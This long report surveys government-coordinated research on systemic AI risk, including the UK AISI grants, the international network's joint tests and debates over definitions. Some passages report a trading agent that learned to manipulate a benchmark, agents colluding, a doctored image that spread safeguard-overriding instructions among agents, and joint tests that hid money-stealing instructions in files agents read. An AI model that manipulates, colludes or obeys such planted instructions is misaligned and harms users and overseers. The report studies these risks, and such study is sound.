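# Government-coordinated research on systemic risks from advanced AI

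## What systemic risk from AI means, and what governments can coordinate

Systemic risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI harms a whole society, market or essential service, usually because many failures coincide or one failure spreads. If one hospital's diagnostic software makes a mistake, the problem is local, and neighbouring hospitals can take its patients. If every hospital in the region runs the same software, they may all make the same mistake at once. Since 2023 governments have funded research on such harms, done some of it themselves and tried to coordinate it between their own departments and with other countries.

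The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for governments, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (models that can perform many tasks) into misuse by people who intend harm, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society and the economy. These categories overlap. For example, someone who tampers with a model that thousands of firms depend on is misusing it and causing systemic damage.

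### Three meanings of one term

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it from the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others, to the European rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Kaufman and Scott's definition, the plainest the paper collects, is the chance of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, adds a severity test, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) quotes and applies to AI. By that test, dependence on a few suppliers of models or computing power is a systemic risk only if it could impair all or part of a sector and seriously hurt the real economy.

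Engineers who study the safety of infrastructure use a similar idea, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on their field. AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI, was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It uses "systemic AI safety" to mean research on "the broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". Its guide for grant applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, illustrates this boundary with AI-generated misinformation. Training a model to be more factual was out of scope, but helping people to trust genuine digital content, even while AI output stays unreliable, was in scope. Similarly, systemic work on cyberattacks looks at how vulnerable the infrastructure is and how to make it less so, rather than measuring how much a model helps an attacker.

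The European Union's AI Act gives the term a narrower, legal meaning. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models (European Commission, *Article 3*). The risk must also affect the EU market significantly, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's rights, health or safety, public security, or society in general. It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", from a model's developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers. Under Article 3(64), capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers whose models have such capabilities and carry systemic risk have extra duties under the Act.

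Which risks legally count as systemic depends on the meaning of "specific", for which Hacker and colleagues set out three readings. If the whole category of risk must be absent from less advanced models, very few risks qualify, because older models can also support cyberattacks and disinformation. If the most advanced models only need to have the relevant ability, many risks qualify, including ordinary false statements. They conclude, with some regret, that an intermediate reading prevails, under which the danger must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in the rest. A risk that is high but roughly equal in old and new models is therefore not systemic in law. They call this a conceptual error, since decades of research on finance looked for systemic risk in the interactions between components and seldom in the properties of a single component.

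The three meanings can classify the same risk differently. Suppose that every ambulance service in a country depends on one cheap scheduling model that is several years behind the best. This is plainly a systemic risk in the general sense. AISI's definition covers it in principle because it concerns deployment, although the institute's stated interest is in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The EU definition very probably excludes it. But the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists help with chemical or biological weapons among its systemic risks, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would classify much of that as misuse.

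### How the harm comes about

Correlated failure is the simplest mechanism, and an example shows why ordinary testing misses it. Ten firms each use an AI tool that errs on 1% of days, and an error stops the firm's work for that day. If the tools fail independently, the probability that all ten firms stop on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If the firms share one tool, it is 0.01. The middle column below shows the case where ten different products share a component, such as an underlying model, that causes a tenth of each product's errors.

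| | Ten independent tools | Ten tools, one common component | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms failing per day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Probability that all ten fail on the same day | 10^-20 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

An inspector who tests each firm alone finds a 1% error rate in every case and cannot tell the columns apart. Someone who counts the days with any failure would even prefer the shared tool. The difference lies entirely in the last row, and seeing it requires knowing which tool each firm uses and what each tool contains. The middle column matters most in practice, because firms that believe they have diversified may have bought the same model under ten brand names.

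Adding more firms does not remove the risk that comes from sharing an AI model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves, for a stylised population of AI agents, that a shared model sets a minimum on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and that this minimum does not fall as the population grows. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and the paper is preliminary. Its numbers are illustrative, so it shows the effect of sharing a model but not how much sharing there is in practice.

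*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation with some fifty contributors, makes the best-known argument on this question. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so many products are likely to rest on a few models. Those models also learned from overlapping data and, increasingly, from one another's output. Hammond and colleagues note that newcomers had recently built competitive models for less money, which would weaken the argument if it continued.

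A cascade, unlike a correlated failure, requires contact between the firms, because the fault spreads when one system's output becomes the next one's input. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this on 100 news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5, an older model, then repeatedly rewrote the article in different styles and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to present systems. The pattern is still useful because the loss came to roughly five points per rewrite, which a check on any single rewrite might well have passed as tolerable.

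Cascades and correlated failures also call for different remedies. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, whether an outbreak dies out or spreads through the population depends on how densely the agents are connected. Dividing the network into segments can therefore contain an outbreak, but it does not protect against a fault that every agent already has. It is also not obvious where to divide the network. Hammond and colleagues point out that the power lines most likely to bring down a grid may be neither the largest nor the most heavily loaded. A regulator that starts with the biggest firms could likewise miss those most likely to set off a cascade.

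A further mechanism is interaction among AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps with tools such as a browser or a payment service. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, where agents cooperate although they ought to compete, as sellers in a market should. Seven factors make these failures likelier:

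- information that one agent has and another lacks
- the shape of the network
- selection pressures, from training and from users' choices
- feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other
- the difficulty of making credible promises
- goals or abilities that appear only in the group
- security holes that exist only between agents

The report describes work by Shearer and colleagues in which a trading agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. Gu and colleagues showed that one doctored image could spread instructions that override safeguards through as many as a million agents during routine exchanges. Each tenfold increase in the population added only a fixed number of steps to the spread. Vallinder and Hughes had successive generations of agents play a game that rewards cooperation. Agents running on Claude cooperated 80 to 90% of the time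 throughout, those on GPT-4 started near 70% and declined, and those on Gemini often stayed below 60%. These were laboratory populations of models that have since been replaced, and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues still described real deployments of many interacting agents as rare. Even so, tests of one agent at a time could not have produced any of these results, and an agent can do exactly what its owner wants while still taking part in a collective failure.

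Over-reliance can occur even when the AI behaves normally. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as a state in which many users or infrastructure companies act on wrong outputs, or are unprepared for AI systems suddenly becoming unavailable. Even a tool that never makes mistakes can do great damage by going offline if staff have stopped practising the task or the organisation has let its older system lapse. How much reliance is acceptable depends on how easily one could replace the model and how critical the task is. AISI also counts systemic under-reliance as a possible problem, since a health service that refuses a useful tool misses out on its benefits.

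The slowest mechanism is the loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have been around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AI takes over the labour, both kinds of steering weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say than one funded by taxes on their work.

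The argument has two more steps. First, where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Second, the systems are connected, so companies that gain from automation can spend the gains on influencing law and public opinion, which speeds up automation. If this continues, people will eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, even if no AI malfunctions or seizes power.

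Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also produce strikes, countermovements and political conflict, and he finds it implausible that one would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues have an answer, which is that the same economic pressures would also act on the politics and culture that opposition relies on. Neither side has measurements. Jedlička's objection is a stronger argument against the outcome being likely than against the mechanism. It also raises a question that research could examine, which is whether institutions that automate keep, lose or regain human control, and how fast.

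### The range of harms, and the charge that the concept is too broad

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, made the most systematic attempt to list the risks researchers count as systemic. They found 1,452 unique documents in three academic databases. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, selected 112 documents for closer reading and included 86 in the final review. From these they drew thirteen categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also list fifty sources of risk, including algorithmic monoculture (the dominance of a few models), automation bias (people's tendency to trust machine output too readily) and dependency on providers.

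The taxonomy catalogues the risks discussed in 86 documents, many of which had not been peer reviewed. Uuk and colleagues do not judge whether any of the risks is plausible, and they list them alphabetically to avoid implying a ranking. They describe their reading of the documents as rapid, with fuller coding to follow. The taxonomy is broad partly because the search included "existential risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk". They also find that systemic risks from AI tend to build up cumulatively, like climate change, whereas systemic risk in finance, where the term originated, is known for sudden collapse.

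One objection to a list that runs from pollution to nuclear weapons is that the concept is too broad to guide research. Hacker and colleagues collect several versions of this objection from legal scholars, who mostly criticize European law. Griffin argues that the AI Act mixes technical risk, social risk and uncertainty in a single notion that is hard to measure. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario fear that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers will model systemic risks in legitimate but incompatible ways, with no principled way to choose among them. Others warn of "risk theatre", an appearance of control. Financial supervisors, by comparison, have fairly explicit mandates and indicators.

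Hacker and colleagues' own remedy is a set of four criteria: the scale of the harm, whether it exceeds the sum of the individual injuries, whether it is irreversible, and whether it spreads in ways that are hard to predict. They also suggest looking at four levels: a single model in wide use, several models that fail in the same way, models inside large online platforms, and models inside institutions such as courts, banks and the police. This helps, and so does studying mechanisms, which are far fewer than the harms. "Systemic risk" is too broad to study directly, but researchers can find out how many hospitals depend on the same model and what they would do without it for a day. The objection still applies when a funder must first choose between a study of hospitals and a study of elections, because knowing the mechanisms does not settle which matters more.

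### Why governments, and what they can coordinate

The example of the ten firms also shows the case for public money. Each firm loses one day in a hundred whether or not it shares a supplier with the others, so none has a reason to pay extra for a different tool, or for research into whether it should. Customers who find all ten closed bear the additional harm. Each firm also knows its own supplier but not its competitors', so none can see the whole system. In Nagaraj and Lee's formal version of this argument, connected firms underinvest in prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far a failure would spread. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to build some of what is needed, such as protocols that let agents communicate, because those make products more useful, but to do too little incident reporting and monitoring. These arguments are based on incentives, and neither work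 measures the shortfall. They justify public research in general but don't show that any given programme is worth its cost.

AISI also wanted to start early, so that it would be ready for much wider AI adoption within two to five years and could find worthwhile interventions before the risks turned into severe harms.

Several kinds of public body can do this work, and their powers differ. An AI safety institute has technical staff and can test models closely. A research council can reach universities through open competitions; UK Research and Innovation, the British funding body, contributed to AISI's grants programme. Regulators can often require firms to hand over information, which a university cannot. A ministry runs or oversees public services and can act on a finding, and an international body can compare countries and trace a failure across borders. In the ten-firm example, the institute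 could measure how often the tool makes mistakes, but probably only the regulator could discover that all ten had bought it.

What these bodies coordinate can be any of five things, and agreement on one does not bring the others with it.

Research agendas are the easiest thing for governments to coordinate. A common list of questions, like AISI's examples for applicants, guides researchers without binding anyone. Governments can also coordinate funding by pooling budgets or timing grants so that together they form a programme.

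Data are harder to coordinate, because the important facts are scattered among firms that may prefer to keep them private, and sometimes nobody has collected them. When AISI wrote its guide, public bodies lacked basic information on how much people used AI for medical and legal questions, and there was no standard way to monitor this use.

In a joint study, several bodies run the same test by the same method so that they can compare the results. Joint studies are especially important for research on interacting agents, because rival developers would have to bring their systems together. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder this, and suggest that governments could broker the tests through their safety institutes.

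Division of labour means agreeing on who studies what. Without such an agreement, three agencies may survey the same banks in the same year while none surveys the water companies.

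## 2023 to early 2025: the first government grants for systemic AI safety

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. Its first staff came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced that April with an initial £100 million. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise", both for the UK and for the rest of the world, when AI advanced quickly and unexpectedly. AISI would evaluate AI systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. It was not a regulator and was not responsible for companies' decisions to release models.

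The first evaluations would cover four areas: effects on society, help to malicious users, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning a system's ability to deceive or evade the people overseeing it. The department's list of effects on society included psychological harm, manipulation, loss of privacy, bias, discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. It expected to do some of this work after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data.

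Most items on that list begin with something a model does to a person, such as giving a biased answer, which a test of the model can detect. Shared dependence on one model was not on the list. The department came closest to addressing that problem in its plans for sharing information, which suggested that AISI might collate data on where and how AI was in use, but this was one suggestion among several. The department also kept the Taskforce's job of finding new uses for AI in public services with its policy staff, so the people who did that job and the people who tested models worked in different parts of the same department.

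### The case for looking beyond the model

On 22 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced up to £8.5 million for research on systemic AI safety. According to the government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, the grants would broaden AISI's remit. Christopher Summerfield, a research director at AISI, would lead the grants programme with Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher on secondment.

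Donelan said the grants came at that point because AISI now had its model testing in place and could turn to "making AI safe across the whole of society". AISI had published its first test results a week earlier. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, none of the five unnamed models could complete longer, more complex tasks without human oversight, and basic jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) worked on all of them. Donelan did not make this argument, but the jailbreaks are a reason to fund systemic work, because if simple prompts can get round a model's safeguards, some of the protection has to come from outside the model.

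The AI Safety Institute (AISI) set out its own argument in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), guidance released on the day of the announcement. Until then AISI had concentrated on how people could misuse models and how models could cause harm by accident. It now argued that the risk from models also depends on "the systems and infrastructure in which they operate". If a model misreads one message in a hundred, the errors are a nuisance in an office where a colleague checks everything, but they could kill someone in an ambulance control room at night. The model gets the same test score in both places, so a government that only tests models cannot tell which use is more dangerous.

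AISI also relied on a forecast, writing when the call for proposals opened in October that it assumed models would become "increasingly capable, personalized, and interconnected". Organisations would be tempted to hand over more important work to more capable models. Personalised models would give different people different answers, which makes it harder for an outsider to know what answers the public is getting. Interconnected models would make cascades more likely. In its examples for applicants, AISI added that models would act on users' behalf and produce better audio and video.

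AISI acknowledged that these were assumptions. It had little evidence that systemic harm was already under way, and said in the same examples that evidence of AI's current effect on public opinion and democratic processes was limited. The programme was partly meant to fund research into those assumptions, which is a reasonable use of a small sum if somebody later checks what the evidence shows.

### The call and the selection

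AISI's guidance had called the awards "fast grants", but the call opened on 15 October 2024, almost five months after they were announced. The government had changed in the meantime. Donelan had spoken of protecting society as a whole, while her successor, Peter Kyle, presented the grants as a way to win public trust so that the country could adopt AI faster. In *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the UK government announced £4 million for the first phase, to fund around 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, with the rest of the £8.5 million to follow "in due course as further phases are launched".

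AISI had never run a grant scheme before, and it relied on two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) to organise the peer review and administer the awards. These were the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mostly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. AISI set the subject and made the final decision on whom to fund. At Seoul the government had also named the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a delivery partner, but the October documents name only the two UKRI bodies. Researchers at the Turing Institute later won one of the grants.

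Universities, companies, charities and public bodies could apply if the project's leader worked in the UK. Up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, allowed three kinds of work: studying the vulnerability of societal systems to frontier AI over the next two to five years, producing new data or insights on the problem, and proposing and testing remedies. Proposals had to be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable".

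Such loose criteria give applicants little guidance, and AISI's list of example problems did more to shape the call. Some examples applied across sectors. AISI asked whether insurers could learn to price both frequent small harms and rare catastrophes, whether AI agents could carry identifiers and keep activity logs so that someone could trace their actions, and whether a circuit-breaking algorithm could help contain a failure, roughly as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash. It also suggested borrowing stress tests and simulations from finance, epidemiology and climate science. Other examples came from ten sectors, including education, energy and the emergency services. For transport, AISI asked how much AI increases the chance that several transport systems fail at once, which is a practical case of the correlated failure of the ten firms.

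The grants programme received more than 300 applications. Reviewers had eight days to score them, from 28 November to 5 December, and UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) asked each volunteer for about three hours. According to *Strengthening AI Resilience*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), more than 150 reviewers took part. That comes to about 450 hours in total, or about an hour and a half per application, divided among everyone who read it. The reviewers shortlisted 82 applications. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged these on merit and potential impact, and AISI selected 20, about one in fifteen of those submitted.

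AISI had warned that it might partly randomise the shortlist. This can be reasonable when reviewers have this little time, because small differences between their scores mean very little. AISI did not mention any randomisation in its later account of the selection.

*Systemic Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's official listing of the call, gave 5 February 2025 as the start date for the twelve-month grants. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February and announced the winners on 3 April.

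### What the twenty projects studied

The table below roughly groups the twenty projects by their titles and AISI's short descriptions. A few could fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a particular sector or workplace | 8 | Newton's Tree, on the oversight of language models in clinics |
| Interaction among AI agents | 3 | Leeds, on agents in telecoms networks |
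| Design or security of the AI system itself | 3 | Imperial College London, on keeping data confidential while a model processes it |
| False information | 2 | Alan Turing Institute, on disinformation after security incidents |
| Personal privacy | 2 | Glasgow and Edinburgh, on AI in smart wearables |
| Accountability and learning from incidents | 2 | Nottingham, on investigating AI incidents |

The Turing Institute's project has the clearest published result. Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell, of its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, used case studies to examine how AI-generated falsehoods add to public disorder after an attack or during another crisis. In *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025*, Stockwell (2025) confirmed that the study was part of AISI's grants programme and offered its material on the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran as evidence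 to the board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

The full report appeared in February 2026. According to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, the researchers counted at least 15 major crises worldwide between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-driven information threats played some part. One was the aftermath of the 2024 Southport murders in England. Regent (2026) reports in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* that Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the suspect, existed to earn advertising money. The researchers concluded that AI-generated misinformation, with little human editing, "played a role" in the falsehoods that followed.

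Other cases concerned chatbots that people used to check the news. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* describes how Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, wrongly claimed that a police video of a London protest was fake, and the claim drew two million views. Grok also identified a deepfake image of the Bondi Beach shooting as real. These errors are closer to systemic risk than the fake news sites are, because everyone who relies on the same chatbot may get the same wrong answer.

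The researchers wanted chatbots to warn users, during an incident, that their answers are unreliable, and they wanted the government to send fact-checking guidance to schools, universities and the public. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that their main request to ministers was a response plan specific to AI, because existing crisis procedures could not handle the speed and scale of the problem. These proposals fit AISI's brief because none of them depends on making a model more truthful.

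The evidence that the problem exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. Fifteen crises involved AI-generated falsehoods, but we don't know how much calmer they would have been without AI, and people spread false names after murders long before chatbots existed. To estimate AI's share, researchers would have to compare similar incidents with and without it, or trace what the people who took part in disorder had seen. A year and £200,000 would probably not be enough for that. But a minister deciding whether to write a crisis plan may not need the estimate, because the plan is cheap and such cases have already occurred.

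Less is publicly known about the rest of the portfolio. AISI's announcement of the awards listed each project's title, leaders and institutions and gave about a line on each theme, but it included no findings.

Carl Macrae at Nottingham took on one of the most useful tasks, developing processes for investigating systemic AI incidents and learning from them. Such processes only help if somebody can make firms use them.

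A team at the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, worked with Emlyn Square on AI in high-hazard environments. The project's results could be put into practice more directly than those of the university projects, because the regulator already inspects many such sites and can change its requirements for them. One arm of government had to win a competition to get this money from another, which is a little odd, but the competition let the regulator propose a problem that AISI might not have thought of.

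Yali Du at King's College London studied how groups of generative agents cooperate, while Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen at Edinburgh put agents into competitive and cooperative games. AISI wanted to know whether competition or collusion can emerge without anyone designing it. Games suit this question because the researcher sets the rewards and knows what collusion would look like. In a real market it is much harder to tell whether two sellers' agents are colluding or have each found the same sensible price. The Leeds project does start from a real industry, telecoms, and looked at how agents make strategic decisions and cooperate there.

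Shoaib Ehsan at Southampton, with Jack Stilgoe at University College London and Michael Milford at Queensland University of Technology, examined models that can work out where a photograph was taken, aiming to assess and reduce the threat to privacy. Whether this threat is systemic is debatable. On the criteria of Hacker and colleagues, it would depend on whether the harm exceeds the sum of the individual injuries. Arguably it does, since people may behave differently once any stranger can tell where any picture was taken.

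Some of the awards also fit poorly with AISI's own scope for the call, which excluded work on making models themselves better. Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang at Oxford received a grant for what AISI described as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory", and Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi, also at Oxford, received one to define, test and certify the safety of agents that operate a computer. These may be good projects, and an agent with control of a computer is a deployed system as much as a model. But they are closer to AISI's existing work on model safety than to the vulnerability of hospitals or power grids. No project title mentions water, food, energy, insurance or the emergency services, all of which were among AISI's examples, and none suggests a count of how many organisations depend on the same model.

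### The larger round

Twenty grants of at most £200,000 each come to at most £4 million of the £8.5 million, leaving at least £4.5 million for the later phases. UKRI had told reviewers to expect "future rounds with more substantial awards", and AISI had told applicants that the results of the first phase would guide the second.

The second phase seems never to have opened. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists the application window as closed, the twenty projects as under way, and no further round. In 2026, AISI wrote on the website of another of its schemes, *The Alignment Project*, that it expected to run more academic grant programmes, but it did not mention systemic safety.

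It is unclear what happened to the remaining £4.5 million. It may have gone to the Challenge Fund, which AISI opened in March 2025, a month before it announced the systemic awards. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the fund's size as £5 million, but the similar amounts do not show that the money was the same. The Treasury may also never have released the balance, or AISI may have chosen to spend it on its own staff, since it had an in-house Societal Resilience team by mid-2025.

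AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its first round awarded more than 60 projects a total of over £27 million, nearly seven times the ceiling of the systemic round. This comparison somewhat overstates AISI's own spending on alignment, because companies, charities and other governments helped to pay for the project. Even so, of the two fields that AISI tried to build with grants, alignment, the one about models, received more of the later funding.

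AISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of the systemic grants. It said in advance that the first phase would succeed if it identified promising directions for larger grants and created a shared understanding of systemic AI safety among the researchers and beyond. The first criterion now matters little because there are no larger grants to direct. One fairly easy way to test the second would be to ask the twenty teams what they now take systemic AI safety to mean and whether they still work on it.

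### Open grants as a way to coordinate

The strongest argument for an open competition is that in 2024 nobody knew who the right researchers were. AISI said it hoped to fund "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". The winners included a maritime company, a clinical software firm, a centre for legal technology, a philosopher and a safety regulator. A small institute staffed mainly by people who test models would have struggled to assemble such a group by invitation. An open call also makes sense when the funder is unsure what question to ask, because the proposals show what worries people in each field. AISI listed crowdsourcing such ideas among the aims of the call, and it could have published an analysis of the 300 proposals, including the 280 or so it rejected, at very little cost.

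Grants coordinate research only partly, though. These grants gave researchers a loose common agenda and brought AISI and UKRI into one programme. AISI also required grantees to attend regular meetings, present work in progress and make any software open source, which helps others build on the results. But each team chose its own methods and measures. A study of clinics and a study of high-hazard sites cannot be combined into an estimate of how much the country depends on AI unless both teams measured dependence in the same way. A grant also gives a university no power to make firms hand over data. The division of topics depended on what researchers proposed, which may be why no team studied the water supply.

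Time was a further constraint. AISI was concerned with risks over two to five years, and Uuk and colleagues found that systemic harms from AI tend to build up slowly. One of the funded themes was the effect of automation on operators' skills. In twelve months a team can interview operators and design training, but it can hardly observe a workforce losing its skills. *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, from the Oxford Robotics Institute, uses the word "strategy" for what were twenty separate seed grants. They could have been the first half of a strategy. Funding many small exploratory studies and then a few large ones is a sensible way to enter an unfamiliar subject, but the small studies are worth much less if the large ones don't follow.

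The international side of the programme also stayed small. At the Seoul summit the government said AISI would aim to work with other countries' institutes on the grants, but Canada's innovation minister did not mention the grants in his quote for the press release. Two of the twenty projects list institutions abroad, in Canada and Australia, as research partners rather than funders. The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes later helped fund the Alignment Project, so governments could pool research money once they had agreed on a subject.

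## 2024 to 2026: national institutes, their remits and their network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its counterparts abroad belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Some take part through a body other than an institute, such as the EU's AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act.

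The plan for an international network of AI safety institutes came out of the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement there, but the membership the US announced in September left them out and included Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think-tank paper partly funded by Microsoft. The US chaired the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November.

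The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its mission statement: advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, developing common practices for testing it, finding shared ways to interpret the tests, and including countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so it does not require members to take any specific action.

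The Network did begin with one subject that plainly concerns society, synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text). Members agreed on a research agenda for reducing its risks, such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse imagery. A fact sheet on the launch from the US standards agency NIST (2024) puts funding for the agenda at more than $11 million. That total includes only the first of South Korea's four annual payments of $1.8 million. Australia put in about $1.4 million a year and private funders about $4.3 million. The largest single sum, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which the next administration closed in 2025.

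Each government spent its own money through its own agency, so the funding was pooled only loosely. It appears to be the only research money the Network has announced for studying an effect of AI on society. Most of the Network's later work has been on how to test models.

### What the institutes tested together

American, British and Singaporean staff ran the pilot exercise in November 2024 on Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 405B. They tested academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, where a model invents something missing from the text it has been told to work from. The main lesson was that small differences in how the teams ran a test could change the result. If two institutes in a joint study report different scores, the cause may therefore be their own procedures.

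Singapore led a second, larger exercise in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages and used them to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and native speakers checked its judgements.

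Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five. In Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning but then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the fraud and leakage tests, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages and simulated tools to avoid real-world harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's money or data to a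 stranger. A third group was vague or risky in a way the user had not noticed, such as a request to publish a set of posts, one of which contained a password.

The larger of the two agents passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller about 23%. Both rates were lower than those for any category in the conversational tests, although the models and tasks were different. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request or, on the vague tasks, if it could not operate its tools, so a 23% pass rate doesn't mean that the agent did harm in the other 77% of tasks. Each result came from a single run, and a gap of two percentage points was about three tasks.

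Seah and colleagues were more interested in the method than the scores. Their most useful finding was that the two models marking the agents' work disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, usually because the models were too lenient. One model recorded that an agent had begun a harmful task but still classed the response as an outright refusal. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a government relying on automatic marking would get its least reliable results in the languages that are already tested least.

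The institutes divided the work unevenly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what each one did, based on the published reports. Singapore and the UK helped to lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Australia ran its own tests in two. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran models in the third, and the AI Office was one of three members to carry out its cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Canada and Kenya translated, checked and analysed results, but the reports don't show either running a model. The US took no part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no further exercise published up to October 2026.

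None of this work measured effects on society. The fraud tests in the third exercise came closest, but they only established whether an agent would carry out a fraudulent request. How much fraud follows also depends on how many criminals have such agents, what banks check and how soon victims notice. The reports describe no test of agents with different owners dealing with each other, which is where Hammond and colleagues expect some of the worst failures. Nobody examined how many organisations relied on the models being tested.

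### New names and narrower remits

The UK was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the change as a way to protect the public and so make it easier for the country to adopt AI. He also said that the institute's work would not change. This was true in one respect, since the institute announced the twenty systemic safety grants seven weeks later.

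The American change came on 3 June 2025 and was more political. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). CIO Dive quoted Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre stayed inside NIST and became the government's main contact for AI companies that want testing or joint research, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month.

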